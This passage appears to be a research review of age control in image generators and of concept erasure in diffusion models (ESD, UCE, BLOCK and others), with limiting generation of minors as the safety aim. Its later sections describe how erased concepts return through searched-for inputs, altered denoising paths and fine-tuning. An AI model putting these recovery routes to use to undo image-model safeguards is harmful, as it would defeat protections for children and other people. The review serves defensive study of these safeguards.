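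Like Concept Sliders, FreeSliders uses the difference between two opposite descriptions, but it calculates the difference while generating the picture and needs no adaptor. This takes about 40% more computation per picture. Across ten image concepts, FreeSliders had a wider range than Concept Sliders (2.85 against 2.54) and changed the rest of the picture less (0.018 against 0.062, where lower is better), but was very slightly less smooth. The difference in range is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.8 for each method, and the averages don't show how either method did on age alone.

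Ezra and colleagues found the same unevenness as in StyleGAN2. Equal changes in a slider's setting can skip whole age ranges, and beyond some point stronger settings only damage the picture. In a solution similar to the earlier one, they find the point where the attribute stops increasing, fit a curve up to that point, and respace the settings so that each step changes CLIP's score by about the same amount. This raised the overall image score of Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11, which suggests that much of the method's apparent weakness came from poorly chosen settings.

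The overall score depends mostly on range. That suits an artist who wants as much control as possible, but a slider that a developer limited to adults would score worse than one without a limit.

### Asking for an age in years

All these sliders use arbitrary units. Duan, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Diffusion Templates*, instead let the user enter an age as a number. Their system adds separate modules to a diffusion model. The age module, which has the same design as the brightness module, turns the number into a signal that the main model uses along with the prompt during generation.

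The researchers show portraits of a dark-haired woman in a suit. As the requested age rises, her wrinkles deepen but she remains recognisable. They don't report how old she looks to people or to an age estimator, so readers can't tell whether a request for 50 produces someone who looks 50 or 42. They list quantitative evaluation as future work.

The colour module takes target values for red, green and blue, which a computer can measure exactly, but the pictures only roughly match them. The model balances the target against the prompt and a realistic appearance. Age probably works the same way, which is a reason to expect some error there too. Errors in age are harder to notice because no program can measure apparent age directly.

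### When another model estimates the age

Most studies of age control rely on a second model to judge the result, and few of them measure age itself.

| Study | What judged the pictures | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Luevano and colleagues | An age-estimation network | Apparent age in years |
| Gandikota and colleagues | CLIP | Match with a description of the edit |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepFace, a face-analysis program | Whether a higher setting gave a higher score |
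| Ye and colleagues | A vision-language model | Quality of the edit on a five-point scale |
| Ezra and colleagues | CLIP | Range and evenness of the change |
| Duan and colleagues | No model | Example pictures only |

Only the StyleGAN2 study reports apparent age in years, and its result combines the generator's errors with the estimator's. If the generator typically misses the requested age by three years, the estimator typically misjudges faces by four, and the two errors are independent, the measured error will be √(3² + 4²) = 5 years. From that total alone, a researcher can't tell how much of the error comes from the generator.

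The problem is worse when a classifier also supplies the training signal. CompSlider learned age from one classifier's scores, on the assumption that a higher score indicates a stronger attribute. But a classifier may give a 65-year-old and an 80-year-old the same 99% probability of being old. Zhu and colleagues sensibly used a different program for testing, which rated the attribute as stronger at the higher setting in 81% of comparisons, averaged over the five sliders.

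None of these studies locates a feature or direction for minor status. They describe age as a gradual change or divide adults into broad groups. The nearest evidence comes from *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), which audited eight image generators by requesting faces in several age groups. It found that faces requested as 10 to 19 often looked like those requested as 20 to 39. A classifier confused the two groups, and the paper attributes this to the generators, not the classifier. The younger group includes 18- and 19-year-olds, so the audit doesn't measure errors at the legal threshold of 18, but it does suggest that these generators have no sharp visual boundary near that age.

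The audit also found that Kolors, SANA and FLUX made middle-aged people look older than Qwen and Wan2.1 did. A developer who has calibrated an age control on one model would therefore have to recalibrate it for another.

### Where to put a lower limit

A developer who wants a generator to draw only adults could limit the requested age, a feature inside the model, or the finished picture.

The easiest limit to build is a minimum requested age, with a program rejecting any lower number. But a request for an adult doesn't guarantee a picture of someone who looks like one. Suppose apparent ages follow a bell curve centered on the requested age, with a standard deviation of three years. About a quarter of the faces would look younger than 18 if the requested age were 20, 1% if it were 25, and about 3 in 100,000 if it were 30. A minimum well above 18 would therefore be much safer, but it would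 exclude many young adults. A check on the number alone also ignores the rest of the prompt, which affects how old someone looks.

A limit inside the model would act on the age direction itself. With a direction v of length 1 and a minimum projection m, the program could correct each activation h as follows:

h′ = h + max(0, m − v · h)v

With a minimum of m = 3.5, an activation that projects to 4.8 stays the same, while one that projects to 2.2 rises to 3.5. This would raise a low age signal whether it came from the prompt or the random noise. But m must correspond to a known apparent age, and the StyleGAN2 results suggest that the right value would differ between groups of people. Any entanglement between age and other features would also change the faces of adults whose activations the program raised. None of the studies described here tests such a limit, so its reliability is unknown.

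An age estimator can screen finished pictures and reject faces that look too young. Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026) used a related check in *VIBE* when they prepared training pictures for an image editor. They used an age slider only to make people older. With sliders for other attributes, such as surprise or muscularity, they rejected any picture in which the person's estimated age had shifted by more than three years. They also required the estimated gender to stay the same and each picture to contain exactly one person.

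The rule was meant to produce clean training data, not to protect children. It is also easier to apply than a legal limit, because it compares two age estimates for the same person. If the estimator overestimates every age by four years, the error cancels out in the difference. With a fixed limit of 18, the same error would let through people who look 14, so a check on finished pictures needs a margin at least as large as the estimator's likely error.

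Who can remove a limit depends mainly on who runs the model. On a company's website, all three limits can run on the company's computers, where users can't access them. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it decides whether to use the separate programs that check the request and the finished picture, or a program that applies an internal limit during generation. The developer of such a model can only build the restriction into its parameters, for example by trying to erase the concept, and other people can still retrain it.

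## Erasing a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure changes an existing model's parameters so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. This takes much less computation than training a new model on filtered pictures. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, put the training time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU hours. Some erasure methods take less than a minute.

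Researchers mostly develop these methods on harmless targets, such as French horns or Van Gogh's style. They can lawfully generate as many test images as they like and count how often the target still appears.

### Training the model away from a concept

Gandikota and Materzyńska's method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means that it continues the training for a short time with a new goal. When a prompt names the concept c, the new model should produce a picture x with this probability:

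P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is how strongly the original model associates the picture x with the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one of a horn and one of a vase, and P_old("French horn" | x) is 0.9 for the horn and 0.1 for the vase. With η = 1, the erased model is nine times as likely to produce the vase as the horn.

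A diffusion model never calculates these probabilities, so ESD converts the goal into a target for the denoiser's noise predictions:

ε_new(x_t, c, t) ← ε_old(x_t, t) − η[ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, t)]

Here x_t is the partly denoised picture at step t. A frozen copy of the original model makes two predictions for it, one with the concept as the prompt and one without a prompt. The difference in the square brackets is what the words "French horn" contribute to the picture. ESD trains the new model to move the same distance in the opposite direction.

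If each prediction had only two numbers, the frozen copy might predict (2.0, 1.0) without a prompt and (2.6, 0.7) for "French horn". The prompt changes the prediction by (0.6, −0.3). With η = 1, subtracting this change from the unprompted prediction gives the target, (1.4, 1.3). The model being trained generates the partly denoised images itself, so training doesn't require collecting photographs of horns.

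Negative prompting applies a similar idea without training. The user or the program names an unwanted concept, and the generator steers away from it at every step. The parameters stay the same, so the effect disappears when someone leaves out the negative prompt.

The effect of ESD depends on which parameters it trains. Training only the cross-attention layers, where the denoiser takes in information from the prompt, removes Van Gogh's style mainly from pictures whose prompt names him. Training the other layers instead removes parts of his style from all pictures, including those in the style of other painters. Gandikota et al. recommend training the other layers to erase objects and nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

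The first version works well on art styles. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21 on average, slightly more than the 3.16 for real works by a different artist with a similar style. The imitations' average fell to 1.12 after ESD and to 2.22 with negative prompting.

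Stronger erasure does more damage. Erasing nudity with η = 1 reduced detected cases by 83% and lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 7%. With η = 10, the reductions were 92% and 34%.

### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) calculates the new weights directly instead of training them. The text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding c. A cross-attention layer multiplies c by two tables of weights to get a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. According to *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), the key guides where something appears in the picture, and the value supplies the visual details.

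UCE changes both tables so that an unwanted word produces the key and value of a different word. "Van Gogh" might produce those of "art", for example. For each table, it looks for the weights W that minimise:

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase and v_i* is the output that each should now have. P is the list of concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay as they were. This problem has an exact solution:

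W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

A small example shows how the edit affects related concepts. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and each output has one, with W_old = (5, 2). "French horn" is (1, 0), so its output is 5. "Banana" is (0, 1), so its output is 2. "Trombone" is (0.8, 0.6), which is close to "French horn", and its output is 5.2.

To erase the horn, a developer sets its target output to 1 and requires the banana's output to stay the same. The solution, W = (1, 2), meets both goals exactly. But the trombone's output also falls, from 5.2 to 2, because the trombone shares most of its embedding with the horn.

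Adding the trombone to the preserved list gives W = (2.28, 2.96). The trombone's output is now 3.6, the banana's has risen to 2.96, and the horn's is 2.28 instead of 1. Two weights can't satisfy all three conditions, so the formula meets none of them exactly. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and can satisfy more conditions, but a long enough list of related concepts causes the same conflict.

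Both teams tested their methods on ten easily recognised types of object. They erased one type at a time from Stable Diffusion, generated 500 pictures of each type, and used an image classifier to label the pictures. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the requested object.

| Erased object | Before | After ESD | After UCE | Other nine, before | Other nine, after ESD | Other nine, after UCE |
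|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 78.7% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 77.4% | 51.5% | 78.7% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 77.4% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 49.4% | 77.0% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

ESD sometimes removed only an object's most distinctive features. When used to erase churches, for example, it removed the crosses but often left the churches. It erased the French horn almost completely, but the classifier then recognised only about half of the other objects. UCE was better at both erasing the target and preserving other objects, even without a list of concepts to preserve. However, a French horn has little in common with a garbage truck or a golf ball, so this test could hardly detect damage to closely related things such as trombones.

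UCE can also erase many concepts at once. After it erased 100 artists, the model's pictures matched their descriptions almost as well as before (a score of 30.1, down from 31.3). At 500 artists, the score fell to 21.1 and picture quality dropped sharply, even though UCE was preserving the other 500 artists in the test. Gandikota and Orgad's team suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later method that handles more than 1,000 simultaneous edits.

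Wei and colleagues trace the remaining trade-off to the sum in UCE's objective. Giving more weight to the preserved concepts leaves the erasure incomplete, and giving them less damages the pictures. Their method allows only changes to W that have almost no effect on the preserved embeddings. No such change exists in the horn example, because the banana and the trombone take up both dimensions. In a real model, the method reduced harmful pictures by 80% but still lowered image quality somewhat.

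### Switching off features

A third approach locates the concept in the model's activations. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) attaches sparse autoencoders to the denoiser, much as Shi and colleagues did for age. It identifies the features that belong to the unwanted concept and blocks them before the activation returns to the denoiser.

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does not use the autoencoder. It compares the denoiser's activations for prompts that contain the concept with those for unrelated prompts. During generation, it replaces the activation values that respond more strongly to the concept with averages from the unrelated prompts.

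Both methods leave the original parameters unchanged, so people who run the model themselves can omit the added part. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to SAeUron and presents BLOCK, a method that builds the features into the model.

### How BLOCK works

In current image generators, the text encoder's output has to pass through a narrow layer before it reaches the part that makes the picture. BLOCK removes this layer and puts a transcoder in its place. A transcoder is a network that learns to give the same output as the layer it replaces while exposing separate features along the way:

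z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

y = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the text encoder's output for one token. W_enc converts it into a much longer list of features, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a column in W_dec. The output y is a constant plus the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder for this layer on 17,600 prompts, each pairing one of 20 objects with one of ten art styles or no style. Training required running only the text encoder and the original layer, so it needed no pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and Flux, two diffusion models, a summary of the prompt also reaches the picture by a second route, and BLOCK replaces a layer there too. Infinity, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, needs only one replacement.

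To erase "Van Gogh", the program first records which features are active for those words. It does the same for an empty prompt. It then pairs each Van Gogh feature i with an empty-prompt feature j and overwrites the first one's column:

new column i = (strength of j in the empty prompt / strength of i for "Van Gogh") × column j

Suppose only two features are active at a time. "Van Gogh" activates features 7 and 12 with strengths 2 and 4, and the empty prompt activates features 3 and 9 with strengths 1 and 2. The edit replaces column 7 with half of column 3, and column 12 with half of column 9. A prompt that mentions Van Gogh then produces 2 × ½ × column 3 + 4 × ½ × column 9, which is the same output the empty prompt gives, so the rest of the model receives no information about the painter.

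BLOCK overwrites every feature that is active for the concept's words, even if the feature is also active for other words. If feature 12 represented paintings in general, BLOCK would also overwrite it in a prompt for a Monet. The method therefore works well only to the extent that the transcoder represents separate concepts with separate features.

### What BLOCK achieved

Kumar and colleagues compared BLOCK with UCE and with LOCOEDIT, a similar method that edits only the layers most responsible for a concept. They used a vision-language model to check whether each picture showed the style or object in its prompt. They published the share of pictures in which the erased concept was missing. The table instead gives the share in which the vision-language model still recognised the concept, next to the same figure for the unedited model.

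| Model and target | Unedited | LOCOEDIT | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, styles | 62.1% | 58.5% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| Flux, styles | 31.8% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| Infinity-2B, styles | 38.8% | 18.7% | 31.4% | 13.2% |
| Infinity-8B, styles | 63.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| SD3.5, objects | 94.3% | 62.1% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| Flux, objects | 95.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B, objects | 95.6% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
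| Infinity-8B, objects | 96.4% | 11.3% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

BLOCK removed the most in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper's headline gain of up to 21 percentage points comes from styles on Flux, where BLOCK had a removal score of 88.6% and UCE had 67.4%. But Flux often fails to produce a requested style, so an unedited copy would have scored about 68%. UCE and LOCOEDIT apparently had no effect on styles there, while BLOCK reduced the share of pictures with the erased style by almost two thirds.

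The results were weakest on SD3.5. BLOCK only halved the share of pictures with the erased style, and an erased object still appeared in about a third of the pictures, twice as often as with UCE. But BLOCK did less damage to other objects, which the judge recognised 93.0% of the time, compared with 82.2% after UCE.

BLOCK's clearest practical advantage is in erasing concepts one after another, as a developer who keeps finding new problems would need to. Repeated edits with UCE or LOCOEDIT accumulate errors. BLOCK gives the same result whether it erases ten concepts together or in turn, and its scores declined only gradually as it erased more concepts. Training the transcoders takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, and each erasure then takes about a second.

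The transcoder is less effective at erasing concepts it wasn't trained on. When Kumar and colleagues trained it on five of ten styles and then erased all ten from SD3.5, the removal score was 71% for the five training styles and 53% for the others. An unedited SD3.5 would score about 38%, so erasure raised the score less than half as much for the other styles.

The researchers tested BLOCK on styles, objects and nudity, but not on age. In the nudity test, the closest of these to a safety application, BLOCK reduced detections on Flux from 605 to 153 and UCE reduced them to 173. The gap between the two methods was much smaller than it was for styles.

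Kumar and colleagues describe the change as permanent, since the model can't work without the layer that contains it. Permanence helps only if the developer has never released the unedited version. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the model has lost the concept or just no longer receives requests for it.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage that the test with ten objects could hardly detect. They chose 25 concepts in five closely related groups, such as an instrument group of French horn, trombone, bassoon, oboe and saxophone. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each of the others, and checked how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right answer.

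Erasing a concept mainly harmed the model's ability to draw other concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model much worse at drawing the other four dog breeds but left most vehicles and buildings unchanged. Erasing concept A could also harm concept B more than erasing B harmed A.

The model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) no matter which concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others, so concepts that a model has barely learned seem to be the easiest to lose.

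The replacement the developer chooses also affects the damage. UCE and similar methods often redirect an unwanted concept to something generic, such as an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues compared seven kinds of replacement. A synonym caused the least damage but hardly erased anything, because it still produced the same picture. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best choice in all five groups was a closely related concept that isn't a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer.

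Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, finds such a relative automatically. It alternates between adjusting the new model to make the following sum small and searching for the replacement r that makes it large:

‖ε_new(c) − ε_old(r)‖² + λ‖ε_new(r) − ε_old(r)‖²

The first term is large if the replacement looks different from the erased concept c, which rules out synonyms. The second is large if erasing c has damaged the replacement, which is most likely when the two are closely related. The search can also mix several concepts into one replacement.

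*OPSD-Erase* (2026) applies the same principle to several erasures at once. It redirects ten everyday objects in the recent generator Z-Image to chosen counterparts, such as cats to dogs, motorcycles to bicycles and wine to milk. It suppressed all ten in a single model, whereas the comparison method suppressed them only partly and did much more harm to other pictures.

Benchmarks have begun to cover such side effects. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compares erasure methods on 33 concepts, with 16,000 prompts per concept, and finds that no method is best in every respect. *EMMA* (2026) adds prompts that refer to a concept indirectly and tests whether erasure makes the model more biased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark specifically for these effects. A developer who looks only at a method's removal score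 would miss most of them.

### Why "child" is hard to erase

Children appear in pictures of families, schools and many other ordinary scenes, often without any mention in the prompt, whereas a French horn rarely appears unless someone asks for one. An erasure that acts only on the word "child" leaves these unprompted pictures unchanged, but one that acts on the appearance of children wherever they occur has to alter every scene in which they are normal. Bui and colleagues' results suggest that related concepts will be damaged most, and "child" has an unusually large number of them.

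The closest neighbour of "child" is "young adult", which corresponds to the trombone in the example with two-number embeddings. Many faces could belong to either age group, whereas a trombone is never partly a French horn. Erasing "child" thoroughly will change how the model draws people in their early twenties, and protecting those images will leave part of the concept in the model.

The blurred boundary between child and adult also complicates the choice of a replacement. Bui and colleagues' rule is to replace a concept with a close relative, which for "child" suggests "young adult". Any other spaniel is an acceptable replacement for the English springer, but a replacement for "child" fails if the person looks 17 and not if they look 19. Redirecting to a middle-aged adult would leave a wider margin but probably cause more damage, because the new image differs more from the original.

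The Princeton undergraduate thesis *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026) tests the erasure of "child" directly, using only ordinary pictures. It applies ESD, UCE and negative prompting to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then uses a detection model to check whether the pictures still show children. The methods were significantly less effective on "child" and other safety-critical concepts than on general object categories, and weaker still when the prompts were more detailed. This held for both versions of Stable Diffusion and for different types of prompt. The thesis concludes that current erasure methods aren't sufficient on their own.

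This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from a student thesis that tests two old models and erasure methods from 2023 or earlier. Adaptive Guided Erasure and BLOCK might do better, but their papers don't test them on "child". The result is consistent with other research on these methods. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for concentrating on the named concept and ignoring how it relates to others. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that methods of this kind remain tied to the wording used during erasure and may miss the broader concept. A detailed prompt gives the model more cues that could lead it to include a person the erased word would have described.

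Developers could respond by erasing related concepts as well. But each additional erasure also damages the concepts closest to it, and UCE's collapse somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists shows that a model can't withstand an unlimited number of erasures.

### Erasing a combination

A developer might prefer to keep the concepts of children and adult content and erase only their combination, since the legal definition of CSAM requires both. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) lists erasing concept combinations among the practical challenges that the literature has underexplored.

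The teapot made of moss from the first section shows the difficulty. Suppose a developer wants a generator that draws teapots and moss but never a moss teapot. ESD would push the model away from everything the phrase "moss teapot" contributes to a picture, most of which is just teapot and moss. BLOCK would overwrite the features active for the two words, so it would probably damage both concepts in every prompt that uses them.

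With UCE, the obstacle is partly arithmetic. If the embedding of the phrase were exactly the sum of its parts, c_moss + c_teapot, the output would be:

W(c_moss + c_teapot) = W c_moss + W c_teapot

If the embedding of "moss teapot" were the plain sum of the embeddings of "moss" and "teapot", preserving the outputs for those two words would also preserve the output for the phrase, and no choice of W could erase the combination alone. A real text encoder reads the whole phrase, so its embedding differs somewhat from that sum. UCE must rely on this difference to erase the combination, and the smaller the difference, the larger the change to W must be.

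Even if such an edit succeeded, it would change only how the model processes the phrase. The denoiser could still draw both ingredients and combine them. Erasing one of the two avoids this problem.

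## What remains of a concept after erasure

If a model no longer draws a French horn on request, it may have lost all trace of French horns, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer link them to the words "French horn". The picture it produces instead is weak evidence of which has happened, because even an unedited diffusion model usually produces a coherent picture from a string of random letters.

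### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways in which erasure could work. A standard rule of probability shows the difference. The chance that a model draws picture x for the prompt c is:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) × P(c | x)

P(x) is how likely the model is to draw x without any prompt, and P(c | x) is how strongly it associates x with the prompt. Lowering either one for pictures of horns makes horns rare when someone asks for them.

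Guidance-based avoidance changes the second factor, so the prompt no longer steers the model towards horns, though the model can still draw them. Destruction-based removal lowers the first factor, so the model can no longer produce horns even though the prompt still steers towards them.

Suppose a model can draw only three things, with these invented probabilities:

| Picture | No prompt | Association with "French horn" | Asked for a horn, unedited | After avoidance | After removal |
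|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 2% | 0.9 | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| Trumpet | 8% | 0.1 | 30% | 8% | 90% |
| Vase | 90% | 0.001 | 3% | 90% | 10% |

Avoidance here makes all three associations equal, so the model responds as if it had no prompt. Removal doesn't change the associations, so the model generates the closest thing it still can, which is a trumpet.

The two accounts therefore predict different behaviour. If a method only avoids the concept, other cues should bring it back, the replacements should vary, and related concepts should be little affected. If it removes the concept, no cue should bring it back, the replacements should be similar, and related concepts are more likely to be damaged.

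### Testing for what is left

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten types of object and three art styles, using more than 100,000 pictures. The methods included UCE and two versions of ESD, one that trains the cross-attention layers and one that trains the other layers. RECE repeats UCE's edit on inputs that would still produce the concept. STEREO searches for such inputs and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction.

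The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under four conditions, averaged over the 13 concepts. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts. The unedited model scored 78% on the concepts to be erased.

| Method | Asked by name | Searched-for input | Half-finished picture | Altered generation | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
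| ESD, cross-attention layers | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| ESD, other layers | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

All seven methods succeed if judged by the first column alone. The second column shows whether any input other than the concept's name still produces the concept. For UCE, such an input restored the concept almost to its original level, so the edit had changed the model's response to the name but left its ability to draw the concept nearly intact.

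The third column shows whether visual context is enough to bring back the erased concept. The unedited model began a picture and the erased model finished it. This test doesn't represent realistic misuse, since anyone who has the unedited model doesn't need the erased one, but it shows what the erased model can still draw. STEREO did well against inputs found by search but much worse here, probably because its training had prepared it only for the first kind of test.

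A related test hid part of a picture and had the model fill the gap. The task-vector model, which had resisted inputs found by search, still completed a recognisable *Starry Night*. The classifier scores from this test are weak evidence that a concept remains, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture that wasn't hidden. Even the best method scored 62%, compared with 78% for the unedited model. A model could also continue a visible brass tube without retaining the concept of a French horn.

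The fourth column shows how often the concept reappears when the prompt stays the same but the denoising process takes a different path. This happened in more than a fifth of cases for UCE and both versions of ESD. For one church prompt, this test recovered the church although two searches for a suitable input had failed, so a model can pass the strongest test on average and still fail a weaker one in a particular case.

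Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model generated in place of the erased concept. As erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector moved the pictures steadily away from the original concept and tended to settle on one replacement. ESD's replacements varied, and stronger erasure changed them less and less. Both results match the predictions, although the researchers note that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent replacements too. UCE, for example, can redirect a name to a replacement the developer chose.

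The final version of the study added a test in which a small classifier steered generation towards the erased concept. This test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. The result is harder to interpret because the classifier had learned to recognise the concept and may have supplied some of the missing information itself.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer a model away from a concept instead of removing it. Developers might accept this because the methods that erase a concept more thoroughly also do more damage to unrelated ones. In the last column of the table, the three methods that best resisted inputs found by search scored 52% to 60% on unrelated concepts, while the other four scored 70% to 75%.

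*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for traces of an erased concept inside the denoiser. Where they are found depends partly on the rule for choosing which parts to examine. Under one rule, every audit of an art style selected the same early block, while under another, every audit skipped that block and selected the same two later ones. Developers therefore can't yet verify erasure by checking a single place in a model.

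### How erased concepts return

Erased concepts have returned in three broad ways. First, erasure usually changes the model's response to particular words, so other inputs can still lead to the same pictures. Second, the picture also depends on the starting noise and the denoising path. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) found so many starting points that lead to erased concepts that erasing them fully may be intractable. Third, later training changes many of the weights that the erasure changed, which can bring a concept back even when nobody intends to.

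The third route matters most for openly released models, since people routinely fine-tune them to draw a particular pet, product or style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased cars, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen pictures of other objects. The share of requests that produced an erased object rose from 19% to 99% with ESD, from 0.2% to 99.5% with EraseDiff, and from 0% to 36% with SDD. It stayed below 5% with UCE and the partly similar MACE.

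UCE did worst in Lu and colleagues' search for other inputs but very well here. The same property may explain both results. UCE changes only how the cross-attention layers read certain words, so the model can still draw the object when given another input. But training on pictures of other objects is unlikely to reconnect those particular words to the erased object. A developer who has tested a method against one way of recovering a concept therefore can't infer how it will perform against others.

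After fine-tuning, some models generated an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when prompted for an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues found this in at least one test for each of MACE, ESD, SDD and even UCE. Prompting only for the erased concept by name would not reveal this problem.

To explain why unrelated pictures can have this effect, the researchers analysed a simplified diffusion model with a single table of weights. They assumed that the erasure had worked perfectly, then calculated a minimum for how far fine-tuning moves the weights back into the erased directions:

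change ≥ 2√(1 − α) × √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

Here α is the share of the image that is picture rather than noise at a given denoising step. The overlap γ is 0 if the new training's directions are at right angles to the erased ones and larger otherwise. The quantity λ is how much the new training pictures vary along the erased directions.

With α = 0.9, λ = 1 and an overlap γ of 0.01, the minimum change is 0.06. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises it to 0.33, because a small push in training moves the weights a long way along directions in which the new pictures hardly vary. The minimum is zero only if γ is exactly zero, which is unlikely in a network whose concepts share so many weights. The proof covers only this linear model, and it gives the size of the change but doesn't show that the concept becomes recognisable again.

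How easily an erased concept returns may also depend on the kind of concept. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) took models that had undergone erasure and trained them further in stages, starting with pictures close in meaning to the erased concept and moving further away. After ESD had erased golf balls by changing the layers outside cross-attention, golf balls returned at checkpoint 1, with checkpoints numbered from 0 to 9. Van Gogh's style returned only at checkpoint 6. The researchers' explanation is that a style depends on many parts of the network at once, while an object is stored more compactly, so training has to change fewer weights to restore it. Two concepts are too few to establish a rule.

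### Making erasure last

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against inputs found by searching for ways to bring an erased concept back. During erasure, one process searches for inputs that still produce the concept while another trains the model to ignore them. STEREO uses this approach. In Lu and colleagues' tests, its return rate was 6%, compared with 32% and 66% for the two versions of ESD, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 53%, about 18 points lower than with ESD. AdvUnlearn, another adversarial training method, is designed to limit this loss. According to Xie and colleagues, it penalises changes in the model's predictions for a list of concepts to be kept.

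In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) trace part of the weakness to methods that decide at the start which units in the network represent a concept and then train only those. The relevant units change after every training step, so the initial selection soon becomes outdated. Their method, TRuST, updates the selection during training. They report that deliberate attempts to recover erased concepts succeeded up to 14 times less often than with earlier methods, with little loss of picture quality. The 14-fold figure comes from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain is smaller.

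These methods prepare a model for unusual inputs, which doesn't necessarily protect it against further training. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, observed that models erased with AdvUnlearn or RECE could still relearn the concept. They blame the harmless related concepts that the model has kept, which give relearning a head start. Their defence simulates relearning in advance and adjusts the model so that:

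g_erased · g_related < 0

The two g's are the directions in which the weights must move to improve pictures of the erased concept and of the related ones. In an ordinary model, these might be (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is 0.5, so moving the weights in the first direction also improves pictures of the related concepts. After meta-unlearning, the second direction might be (−0.5, 0.87), which makes the dot product −0.5. Every step towards relearning the erased concept then damages the related ones it depends on. Gao and colleagues illustrate this on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with cartoon characters such as Snoopy and the styles of individual painters.

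Aladawi and colleagues object that this self-destruction doesn't distinguish malicious training from legitimate training. They also say it takes about two hours on expensive hardware, compared with about six minutes for their own method, which trains an erased model a little further while blocking changes in directions that matter for visually similar concepts.

With this extra training, the peak share of pictures in which a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style fell from 71% to 29%, one point below the threshold at which the researchers counted the style as having returned. Golf balls still returned, but at checkpoint 4 instead of 1. The defence gave no improvement for golf balls when ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers, and it couldn't help where UCE had failed to erase them. The paper presents the blocking as a guarantee against later training, but the returning golf balls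 contradict this. The restriction applies while the developer hardens the model, and nothing enforces it when someone else trains the model afterwards.

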